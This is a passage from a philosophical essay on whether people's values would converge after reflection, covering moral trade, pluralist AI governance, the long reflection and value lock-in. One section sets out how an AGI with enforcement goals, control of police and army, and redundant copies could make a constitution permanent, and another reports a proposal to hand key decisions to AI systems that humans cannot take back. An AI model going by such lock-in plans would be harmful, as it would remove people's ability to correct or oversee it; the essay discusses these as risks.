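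Two people who both became classical utilitarians might still disagree about the best future. They would have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that shared human preferences could lead both people to the same answers, because there are so many possible ones.

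The realist half of this argument is less convincing. Equality between men and women would have seemed alien to most people in ancient Rome, but hundreds of millions now want it. If each generation can learn to care about something its parents found strange, a moral truth that seems alien today might eventually motivate people. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think convergence is more likely if realism is true.

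The anti-realist half depends on how fussy people's values would be after reflection, since people with easygoing values would need only rough agreement.

### Simulating people who reflect

Computer simulations can show how far reflection brings people together under simple assumptions. One set uses Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her beliefs and her theory until no change improves her score. Each simulation has seven meaningless sentences connected by five to eight random arguments. Two imaginary people accept the same arguments and use the same weights (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), but start with different random beliefs.

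There were 13,000 such pairs, or 26,000 starting points. An end point counted as a full equilibrium only if no possible state had a higher score and the theory implied exactly what the person believed. About 52 percent of the starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 percent of those led to only one. The rest led to several because the model breaks ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 27 percent of those the two people ended up with the same beliefs.

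Reflection made people's beliefs only slightly more similar, measured sentence by sentence, but it did more to remove contradictions between them. Two sets of beliefs are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people could reach a full equilibrium, 7 percent were compatible before reflection and 31 percent afterwards. Of the incompatible pairs, 27 percent became compatible, but 17 percent of the compatible pairs became incompatible.

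Another set of simulations tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 random sets of arguments. For a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these produced only about 22 different sets of final beliefs. But for every sentence, some simulated people ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

The agreement seems to come mainly from the preference for simple theories that explain a lot, since a larger share of the pairs ended up compatible when this preference had more weight. But the preference could lead people to compatible views even if those views are false. The sentences had no meaning, so the results cannot show whether reflection makes moral beliefs more accurate.

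The simulated people also had more in common than real people do, since they agreed about every argument and weighed simplicity in the same way. But they never talked to each other, and real people who discover that they disagree may reconsider. Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a different model and found even less reason for optimism. They argue that people with the same starting point can reach different equilibria because of small differences in how they make principles and cases fit together.

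### Whether ethicists act on their conclusions

Professional ethicists have spent much more time on moral reflection than most people, so if reflection makes people want to do what is right, one might expect ethicists to behave better. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared ethicists with other academics on 18 measures. They checked voting records in five American states, sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, and counted the cups that audiences left behind at philosophy conferences.

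On 15 of the measures, they found no statistically significant difference. Ethics books were missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books (8.5 percent against 5.7 percent), and the results of two measures of charitable giving depended on which group they compared with the ethicists. Across 17 of the measures combined, ethicists had broken the relevant norm in 20.8 percent of cases and other philosophers in 21.1 percent.

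They also surveyed professors about their moral views and their behaviour. The table shows some of the answers, along with replies to the emails.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Thought a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
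| Said they gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to the student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The ethicists differed from other professors far more in their views about meat than in what they ate for dinner. Some may have acted on their views, since 27 percent said they never ate the meat of mammals, compared with 20 percent of other philosophers and 14 percent of professors in other subjects. Across all the issues, however, the correlation between people's moral views and their behavior was about as weak for ethicists (0.20) as for other philosophers (0.24) and other professors (0.16).

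All these studies came from one research group. A later survey of 417 German-speaking professors, described in Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019), used similar methods and found broadly the same results. Rust and Schwitzgebel see their findings as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning strongly influences how people behave (*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, 2013).

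The findings suggest that people could converge on accurate moral beliefs without much change in what they do. But nobody knows how the same ethicists would have behaved if they had studied another subject, and minor behavior, such as leaving a cup behind, is a poor guide to how someone would treat a billion digital minds. A person who can't give up steak might still vote to ban it for everyone. Decisions about the far future may be more like that vote than like choosing dinner, because people often make them together and bear little of the burden themselves.

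### Morality as competition for status

Dai doubts that most people would reflect the way the optimists imagine. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), he considers someone who takes guidance from an imagined, wiser version of himself and is inclined to stop if it tells him "don't". He contrasts this with Will Storr's account in *The Status Game*, in which people display their morality to gain standing in their group. Dai thinks Storr's account describes most people better and fits both history and the people around him.

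If an owner condemns digital slavery because her friends admire people who condemn it, new evidence about what the servants feel may not affect her view, but her friends' opinions would. More intelligence might only make her better at defending whatever they admire. A whole society could even converge in this way on whichever moral view won the most admiration, and its members could care about that view passionately without it being accurate.

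Dai adds that the problem is hard to discuss because people lose status when they admit to seeking it. He suspects that better technology and better philosophy may both fail to fix this. He has also become more pessimistic about using a long pause to work out our values, because cultures' morals seem to change through unstable, poorly understood processes rather than through steady progress by philosophers.

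Dai acknowledges that there is little scientific work on this view of morality. He also has no good explanation of why anyone tries to be impartial, which is puzzling if morality exists to help people succeed in their own group. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists expressed stricter standards than their colleagues but did not behave better, which fits his view and ordinary weakness of will equally well.

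Competition for status can also help people find the truth. Scientists often gain prestige by showing that a rival is wrong. This works partly because an experiment can refute even a famous scientist's claim. Moral philosophers have few comparable checks, so success in their competition depends much more on what other people already find convincing. A society that admired people for changing their minds might do better than one that admired loyalty, though its members would still need to recognise good reasons to do so.

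### MacAskill's estimates

MacAskill has changed his estimate of how much these difficulties reduce the value of the future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought if humanity survived, the future's expected value would be less than 1 percent of what it could be. After hearing some of the arguments in Forethought's essay, he raised this to nearly 10 percent, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5 to 10 percent. He and Moorhouse now place more hope in a minority reaching the right view and trading with everyone else than in general agreement.

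These figures are judgements, not results from experiments or historical records, and MacAskill raised his estimate about tenfold because of philosophical arguments. They still affect what he thinks people should work on. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and the future would be worth 10 percent of the best achievable if humanity survived, the expected value is 8 percent of the best. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10 percent, while making sure that any surviving civilisation achieved the best future would raise it to 80 percent.

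Someone who expects no convergence at all might conclude that she should seek as much power as possible, so that her own values prevail. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she had all the power. By devoting her life to gaining power, she might multiply her share by 100 and raise the future's value to about a millionth of that amount.

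They think she could do more good if humans, and perhaps aliens and AI systems, would tend to converge on the right view. With the figures above, increasing the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add a millionth of the best future's value (0.00001 × 0.1). A lifetime of seeking power would add about as much if nobody converged. They believe one person could achieve more than that, so they recommend acting mainly as though convergence is possible.

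This comparison assumes that the best future matters equally in both cases. If people don't converge because nothing is valuable independently of what they want, she has to decide how to compare a future that is best by her own standards with one that is best by standards everyone would come to share. MacAskill says his own preferences give much more weight to the world in which people converge, but he calls this reason much more debatable, and someone with other preferences could reasonably disagree.

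## Whether compromise and good institutions could do without agreement

Catholics and atheists have never settled whether God exists, but in many countries they live on the same streets and accept the same courts' decisions. A critic of Dai's argument can say that the future should work the same way. On this view, people need fair rules for living with those who disagree with them, and they can manage without correct philosophy. Doubts about whether reflection would lead people to agree don't affect this objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind.

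### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and she gives little to charity. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight poverty, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that he will stop eating meat as long as she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, although neither has persuaded the other. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ.

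People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, and both donors would rather give the $2,000 to Oxfam. Suppose instead that each thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then believes that the two donations together do as much good as $500 for their own campaign. They should still agree to give the money to Oxfam if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

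Such deals are rare today. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped Americans in different states swap votes, and a court later ruled this was legal. Another site was meant to match donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, and even Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat anyway.

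### Dividing the galaxies

Moral trade could achieve much more in the distant future, because some people care mainly about what is near them and others don't mind where good things happen. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians settle all the other galaxies.

Suppose "homebodies" care only about the Milky Way, so they measure the future's value by the share of the Milky Way they run. "Expansionists" care equally about each of the 20 billion galaxies that people could reach. They have a millionth of the world's power. The table shows how much of the best possible future each group gets, by its own standards.

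| | Homebodies | Expansionists |
|---|---|---|
| They divide every galaxy in proportion to power | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Homebodies take the Milky Way and expansionists take the rest | 1 | 0.99999999995 |

The expansionists give up their tiny share of the Milky Way and get almost a million times as much of what they want, and the homebodies gain slightly too. Both groups get a mostly-great future by their own standards without having to find out who is right.

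If the homebodies were instead people who wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with temples, each galaxy one group gained would be lost to the other. The expansionists could then get more than their millionth only if the temple-builders accepted less.

They could still trade if the same galaxy could serve both groups. Suppose each group values a galaxy filled with temples of joyful worshippers 80 percent as much as one devoted to its own favourite use. If the groups had equal power, both would prefer sharing every galaxy, which gives each 0.8, to splitting the galaxies, which gives each 0.5. But the expansionists have few galaxies to offer. If they convert one to shared use, the temple-builders gain 0.8. The temple-builders can then convert up to four of their own in return without ending up worse off, since they lose 0.2 on each. The expansionists would get 0.8 from each of five galaxies,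 or 4 in total, up from 1. So trade can at most quadruple their share, to four millionths.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even this is optimistic for views on which value grows in proportion to resources, because the best use of a galaxy on each view is probably very specific. Groups with similar values may have the least to trade. For example, people who worship different gods can't build a temple that suits both groups, but either group could trade with environmentalists.

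They also expect more competition for distant galaxies as people get richer and satisfy their other desires. They roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people whose desires grow in proportion to resources. If the right moral view sets no limit on value, and trade adds little, altruists who hold that view might secure only about 1 percent of what the future could be worth.

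### What trade requires

Trade can give people with the right view more influence, but somebody must hold that view first. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that at least one person in a million would reach it under good conditions and want to spend most of their resources on it. This condition is much easier to meet than general agreement. But if nobody cares about digital servants, their owners won't be offered anything in exchange for treating them well.

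Power must also be spread widely. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to hold the right view. A group of 10,000 people chosen at random would almost certainly include at least one such person, but for a group of ten the chance would be about 1 percent. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and people who fight their way to power may be worse than average. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor as the builder of superintelligence. Dai is less hopeful, because he thinks the economics of very capable AI may favour concentrated power and leave no good solution.

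Majorities can prevent trade too. In his forum summary of the essay, Will MacAskill points out that most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably the best things anyone can buy if hedonism is true. A future majority might likewise ban the experiences that a minority values most.

The timing of a bargain can also affect its result. If people divided up the future now, many would settle for comfort and security and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once they were rich, they might want the galaxies too. So an early bargain could be easier to reach, but people would make it before they had thought much about what they were giving away.

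### Threats

A group that can trade can also extort. Suppose a humane group and a ruthless group control 50 galaxies each. The humane group values a galaxy of happy minds at 1 and a galaxy of miserable minds at −10. The ruthless group cares only about how many galaxies it controls. It threatens to fill one galaxy with miserable minds unless the humane group hands over nine of its own. The humane group would lose 9 units of value by complying and 10 by refusing, so it has a reason to comply if it believes the threat. If it complies, the ruthless group has a reason to make another threat.

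Refusing could be worse. If the ruthless group filled five galaxies with misery, this would cancel out all the good in the humane group's 50. If it filled six, the humane group would consider the whole future worse than extinction. The humane group would also be less willing to make threats, so it could lose most of its galaxies even if nobody carried out a threat.

How much damage threats cause depends on which moral view is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach roughly these conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

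| What the correct view implies | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, bad things cancel good ones before the limit applies, and bad things don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| The same, except that bad things weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad things count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
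| Value has no upper limit | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely in most cases |

They conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. But they admit they haven't studied the problem closely. Researchers have published little about it, partly because they worry that spreading the ideas would encourage threats.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent systems to make contracts unbreakable. This would solve much of Ord's problem of trust, but it would also let groups bind themselves to carry out threats, so better contracts won't necessarily help. A law against extortion might benefit everyone in the long run, but those who expect to profit from extortion have a reason to oppose it.

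### Living with permanent disagreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse still hope that some of the people who trade will be right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, propose an approach to AI safety that does not depend on this hope. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They think many people in the field assume that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics, an assumption they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence".

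Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replaced that axiom found other geometries that were just as consistent, including one that describes the surface of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suspect that a theory of AI safety can likewise work without assuming convergence. They recommend dropping the assumption because many disagreements seem to persist however much education, information and time people have.

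They replace convergence with an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge patchwork quilt. In this picture, each community keeps its own norms, while courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold the communities together. Legislators can disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws, because they follow the same procedures. Some people obey a law they dislike because they respect the court that upheld it, and others because they fear the police.

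Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit into this arrangement. The systems would have enough information about their surroundings to behave appropriately, and would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority, so that no person, company or AI system could dominate the rest. One city might then ban the ownership of digital servants while another allowed it, and courts would decide cases where an owner moved between them.

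*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. On this account, a thought is rational if it is a likely next step given the evidence and the community's standards of argument, which members uphold by rewarding and punishing one another. If so, philosophy may have no single method for a theory to describe. But on the same account, scientists' standards gain support when they lead to successful predictions, so some standards can be better than others for some purposes. The pluralist position is therefore more plausible in ethics, where people lack that kind of feedback, than in science.

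The evidence for permanent disagreement is weaker than Leibo and colleagues suggest, because people have done little moral reflection so far. But it is still enough reason not to rely on agreement.

Critics might also accuse pluralists of relativism. Leibo and colleagues reply that any society needs strong institutions, whatever its values, and that people can study rigorously which institutions keep the peace. They accept that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely shared rules of procedure and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as human inventions that protect pluralism, not as timeless truths. Their main concern is to stop conflict from getting out of control. But a society could keep conflict under control for centuries while doing a terrible wrong to contented servants, who don't start conflicts.

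### Rule by those who claim to know

Leibo and colleagues also fear that any attempt to find and apply a single correct vision will become coercive, because it treats everyone with a different view as mistaken. Liberals have long had a similar worry. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can oppress them in the name of those selves. Theories of idealised values seem easy to abuse in this way. A government could ignore what its citizens say, announce what they would say after reflection, and claim to be respecting their wishes.

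Even a government with the right answer might lack the authority to impose it. A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but she still needs the patient's consent.

The worry applies to some current proposals. On Forethought's podcast, Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argued that the most likely route to a great future is to hand the most important decisions to AI systems that people trust to do moral philosophy. He leans towards telling them to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to end up the same. He and Moorhouse also discussed whether humans should be able to take back control. If humans couldn't, people who rejected the systems' answers would have to live under those answers permanently.

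In *Better Futures*, MacAskill says he does not discuss whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. He and Moorhouse also leave aside the possibility that people with the right view win by force, because they see no reason to think such people are more likely to win than others. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to share the liberal worry, since if society lets people rule because they claim to have the right answers, people with the wrong answers will claim this too.

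But none of this is a reason not to look for the answers. Abolitionists thought slavery was wrong whatever slaveholders believed, yet many of them tried to end it by persuasion. If a theory of philosophical reasoning convinced everyone, as Dai hopes, rulers would not have to impose it on anyone. The danger arises if it convinces only people with power, who could then impose it on everyone else.

### What a bargain has to settle first

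The main reply to the pluralists is that institutions already contain answers to moral questions. A democracy that gives each person one vote has to decide who is a person, and wrongly including or excluding digital minds could be disastrous. Omitting them from a constitution also decides the question, because in practice it leaves them without a vote.

The United States once had a patchwork of this kind. Its constitution let some states keep slavery while others abolished it, and gave slaveholders more power by counting three-fifths of a state's slaves when allocating seats in Congress. White politicians made a series of compromises that helped hold the country together for over seventy years, but the slaves had no part in the bargaining.

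A market in moral goods also needs rules about what people may sell. Suppose an owner offers to stop hurting his servant if its sympathisers pay him. If he has a right to hurt it, he is giving up something that belongs to him, so this is a trade. Otherwise, it is extortion. So people can't ban threats without first deciding what everyone is entitled to do. Ord also notes that people might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He thinks advocates would withdraw their offers if they believed the offers were making things worse.

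Sympathisers could do a lot for beings that can't bargain for themselves. Suppose there are a billion servants, and their owners would treat them decently for $5 per servant per year. Ten million sympathisers could pay for this by giving $500 a year each. But if decent treatment cost $1,000 per servant per year, each sympathiser would have to give $100,000 a year. The servants' welfare would depend on how many sympathisers they had and how rich those sympathisers were. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing to compensate the slaves. Abolition was a great improvement, but its terms favoured the owners because they had a say in the bargain and the slaves didn't.

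Ord accepts that moral trade is certain to improve things only by the standards of those who take part. He thinks it would probably also improve things by the standards of the correct moral view, since people's views are likely to cluster near it. That assumption is reasonable for familiar questions like poverty, but less so for digital minds, because people could easily be wrong about them in the same way.

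The objection doesn't refute the weak claim, because a fair procedure that leaves a billion servants in misery is still much worse than one that doesn't. It partly succeeds against the middle claim. People could leave many questions about population ethics and the best use of galaxies to different groups, provided that some groups answer them well and the groups don't all want the same galaxies. But before people can rely on a bargain's results, they must decide who takes part, what each party owns at the start, and which offers count as threats. If the bargain is irreversible, they need a reliable way to answer these questions before they make it.

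The objection weakens the strong claim most, because people have built courts and legislatures that work tolerably well without a theory of philosophical reasoning, and could probably improve them without one. It also defeats the version of the claim that requires everyone to agree about how to deliberate, because groups that never agree might still each get most of what they value.

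## Postponing irreversible decisions until the questions are answered

A society that hasn't yet worked out who should take part in a bargain can postpone it. The long reflection applies this policy to all of humanity's irreversible decisions. People would first make themselves safe, then work out what is valuable, and only then do things they couldn't undo.

### Safety, reflection and then the stars

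Ord sets out these stages in *The Precipice*. He calls the first "existential security", a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse or a dystopia that people can never escape.

Safety comes first because reflection takes time. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he put this century's existential risk at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 83 million. A steady risk of 1 percent per century would raise the chance to 37 percent. *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of Ord's book, quotes his example of a safe path, in which the risk starts at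 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth each century. Humanity would then have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Proposals for the length of the reflection range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years, according to the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*. In a 2018 interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He compared this to thinking about your values before you choose a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same proportion of it as about seven hours is of an 80-year life.

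### What people could not do in the meantime

MacAskill wants people to hold off on settling other star systems or committing civilisation to one way of life. He would also rule out telling obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, which he called "quite a reckless thing to do". People could still do whatever seems good on almost any moral view, such as ending poverty, learning more about the world and becoming more intelligent or empathetic. In his book, Ord expects people to carry on with other projects during the reflection, and many to take only a passing interest in it.

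It is hard to say whether allowing the sale of digital servants is an irreversible decision. If companies may sell them during the reflection, people may grow used to owning them long before anyone has worked out whether owning them is wrong. A government that bans the sales has already acted on one answer to that question, although it could lift the ban later.

MacAskill left open who would decide that the reflection is over, and said he would like to see more work on how to structure it. He hoped people with different values would find a goal they could all support. If they couldn't, they might compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and other familiar kinds of flourishing, and other parts pursuing pure bliss. Ord has said he wants the reflection to end in a conclusion that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than at the point when rival groups stop fighting.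 He also writes in *The Precipice* that people needn't finish reflecting before they do anything bold, as long as they are confident enough about their general direction before each irreversible step. But somebody would still have to judge whether they were confident enough. If that judgement required unanimity, one stubborn group could prolong the reflection forever, and if it required a simple majority, 51 percent of voters could end it after a single election.

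### How values could become permanent

Postponing irreversible decisions matters most if people would otherwise make them soon. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that they might. He estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

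He takes his account of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-In* by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under their definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A society can therefore keep changing after lock-in, as long as it stays within a narrow range of paths.

The mechanism they describe in most detail relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. Suppose a world government wants to make its constitution permanent. On MacAskill's summary, it could:

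1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal
2. give this AGI control of the police and army, or make every military and police robot obey the constitution, and stop anyone from building robots that don't
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all
4. start up an original copy from time to time to check that the systems in charge have kept the same goals.

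MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. If an AGI enforced a constitution that classed digital servants as property, they could remain property for as long as the AGI ran. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify what the other's machines would do.

Values have kept changing partly because rulers die and children disagree with their parents. Several other technologies would remove such causes of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People may also one day choose the values of the beings they create. A dictator then wouldn't need to spy on citizens, because he could design them to be loyal. Even a democracy could stop its own moral progress by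 giving each new generation the views of the last. People might also alter their own minds. For example, a believer might make his faith unshakeable to prove his devotion.

Settling space could make an early distribution of power permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever takes it first can keep it. MacAskill thinks the energy the Sun puts out in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. So settlement could become possible soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress.

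Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. They could secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if their risk of losing power falls fast enough. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, they will eventually lose power. If it starts at 10 percent and halves each period, they have about an 81 percent chance of keeping power forever. Ord's example of existential security uses the same arithmetic, so the stability that protects humanity from catastrophe could also keep a tyrant in power.

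### Doubts about lock-in

Nearly every empire and creed that its founders thought eternal has ended or changed beyond recognition, which gives some reason to doubt that values and institutions can become permanent. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but people already know that a roulette ball will settle. MacAskill's evidence that history will settle too is a list of technologies, most of which nobody has built.

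The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power that dominated Earth would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Its dominance would therefore not be permanent, though a billion years of misery for digital servants would still be terrible.

A reader of MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* thought that people who could redesign themselves and their descendants would make society less stable. This seems right if many people experiment and none of them can stop the rest. But if one group already holds most of the power, it could cause lock-in just by choosing to make its own values permanent.

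Other critics think that the effects of everything except extinction will fade over millions of years. MacAskill answers that extinction is less special than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if nothing on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. So preventing extinction mostly affects who uses the resources there, and anyone who thinks it worthwhile is already judging that some civilisations are better than others.

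### The cost of a thousand years

Waiting wastes resources, because stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach in the meantime. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the supercluster of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people who live for 100 years, every second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. Even so, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years.

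Ord estimates that we lose access to about one part in five billion of the reachable resources each year. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and the furthest that people could ever reach are now about 16.5 billion light years away. This distance shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. That is about four of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A delay of 1,000 years would put about 4,000 galaxies, or one part in five million, out of reach.

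Suppose that if people don't wait, the future will be worth 10 percent of the best achievable, the upper end of MacAskill's estimate. Suppose also that 1,000 years of reflection would raise the chance of a future worth 90 percent by one percentage point. Reflection would raise the future's expected value from 10 percent to 10.8 percent. The galaxies lost by waiting would reduce it by about 0.000002 percentage points, so the gain is roughly 400,000 times the loss.

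This result depends on what other harm a delay does. The table shows how long people could delay for the same improvement before the delay did more harm than good.

| What the delay costs | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| Only the galaxies that move out of reach | About 400 million years |
| A 0.1% risk of extinction per century | About 7,700 years |
| A 1% risk of extinction per century | About 770 years |
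| 2% of the future's value per year, because later lives count for less | About 4 years |

The rows about extinction assume that people would have escaped the risk by spreading out at once. If settling space would also be dangerous, people could reasonably wait longer.

The first row assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, that value grows in proportion to resources, and that creating happy people is as important as helping those who already exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today wouldn't mind losing galaxies that their descendants might have used. But she might strongly object if the reflection delayed treatments for ageing, because everyone she cares about would die in its first century or so.

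On most of these assumptions, the value of delay depends very little on the galaxies and mostly on the risk of catastrophe in the meantime and whether reflection improves the future at all. If 1,000 years of reflection made people more dogmatic and lowered the chance of a great future by one percentage point, the loss would be as large as the gain in the example.

### Whether only a world government could prevent change

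Hanson thinks the long reflection would be oppressive. In the 2021 post quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he observes that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, cities came to depend on electricity without any government deciding that they should, and no government could now undo it. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson says that coordination would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world of debate and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, and it could itself become a lock-in.

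One participant in the discussion replied that people could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answered that, with unlimited resources, perhaps everything except extinction is reversible, so this rule would forbid almost nothing.

A narrower ban, only on launching spacecraft to other galaxies at close to the speed of light, might avoid this dilemma, because nobody could recall such a spacecraft and the ban would leave most of life unaffected. Enforcing even this ban would require all the major powers to inspect each other. The ban would also still allow other changes to society that might prove permanent. Another participant doubted that any government could pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and then spend the next thousand years forbidding people to live past 120.

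Some people in the discussion thought Hanson's objection was right but not decisive. One preferred even endless reflection to the destruction of humanity by AI, or to unrestrained competition among copied and edited human minds. Others pointed out that for most of history people lived in societies that hardly changed, so people might tolerate stasis better than Hanson expects. That is some evidence that they could endure it, but not that they would reason well during it. If the economy stopped growing, a group could become richer only at the expense of others, so it would have more reason to use moral arguments against them.

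Even with a growing economy, people might reason badly if they stopped trying things out. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on the Bentham's Bulldog blog, warned that errors build up in long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against the world. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a 20-step argument has about a 36 percent chance of containing no mistake. The reader wanted people to reflect while they expand into space. But communities could get much of the relevant experience on Earth by trying different ways of living. And some errors, such as a wrong view about contented servants, might persist however far people expanded.

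### Whether there is a path to the long reflection

Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) argues that people can't finish making themselves safe before they take irreversible decisions. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people are supposed to reflect before making that kind of choice. MacAskill also imagined that people might enhance their minds before they reflect, but whether to do so is one of the questions they would be reflecting on. The EA Forum Wiki makes the broader criticism that people constantly have to trade safety against keeping their options open, so it may not make sense to put one before the other.

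This is a good objection to a strict sequence of stages, but a weaker objection to choosing the more reversible of two ways to reduce a risk. For example, a treaty that countries must renew every 20 years might reduce the risk of nuclear war less than a world government would, but it would be much easier to abandon if it turned out to be a mistake.

The reflection might also collapse. Stocker asks why 500 generations would give up gains for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. A group that expected a large reward for reaching the galaxies first would be tempted to leave early. He argues that if everyone knew this, they would expect the reflection to fail and be even more tempted to leave early, so the chance of completing it would be zero.

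That last step doesn't follow. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, leaving first at 60, and being left behind at 10. It does better to wait if it is more than about 56 percent confident that everyone else will wait too. Mistrust could destroy the reflection, but inspections could sustain it by letting groups trust each other. Stocker would be right if some group that nobody could stop valued leaving first at more than 100.

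Time is still a serious problem because the risk that someone breaks the agreement accumulates. Even if that risk is only one in 10,000 each year, the agreement has a 99 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

Stocker thinks the best reply to his argument is that the reflection could be very short. By one estimate, all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. But people would first have to build the computer, and they could make disastrous choices while building it.

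He also doubts that the philosophers would be impartial. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people had reached the reflection by creating and deleting trillions of conscious programs, they would have a strong motive to conclude that the programs didn't matter.

### Options that nobody uses well

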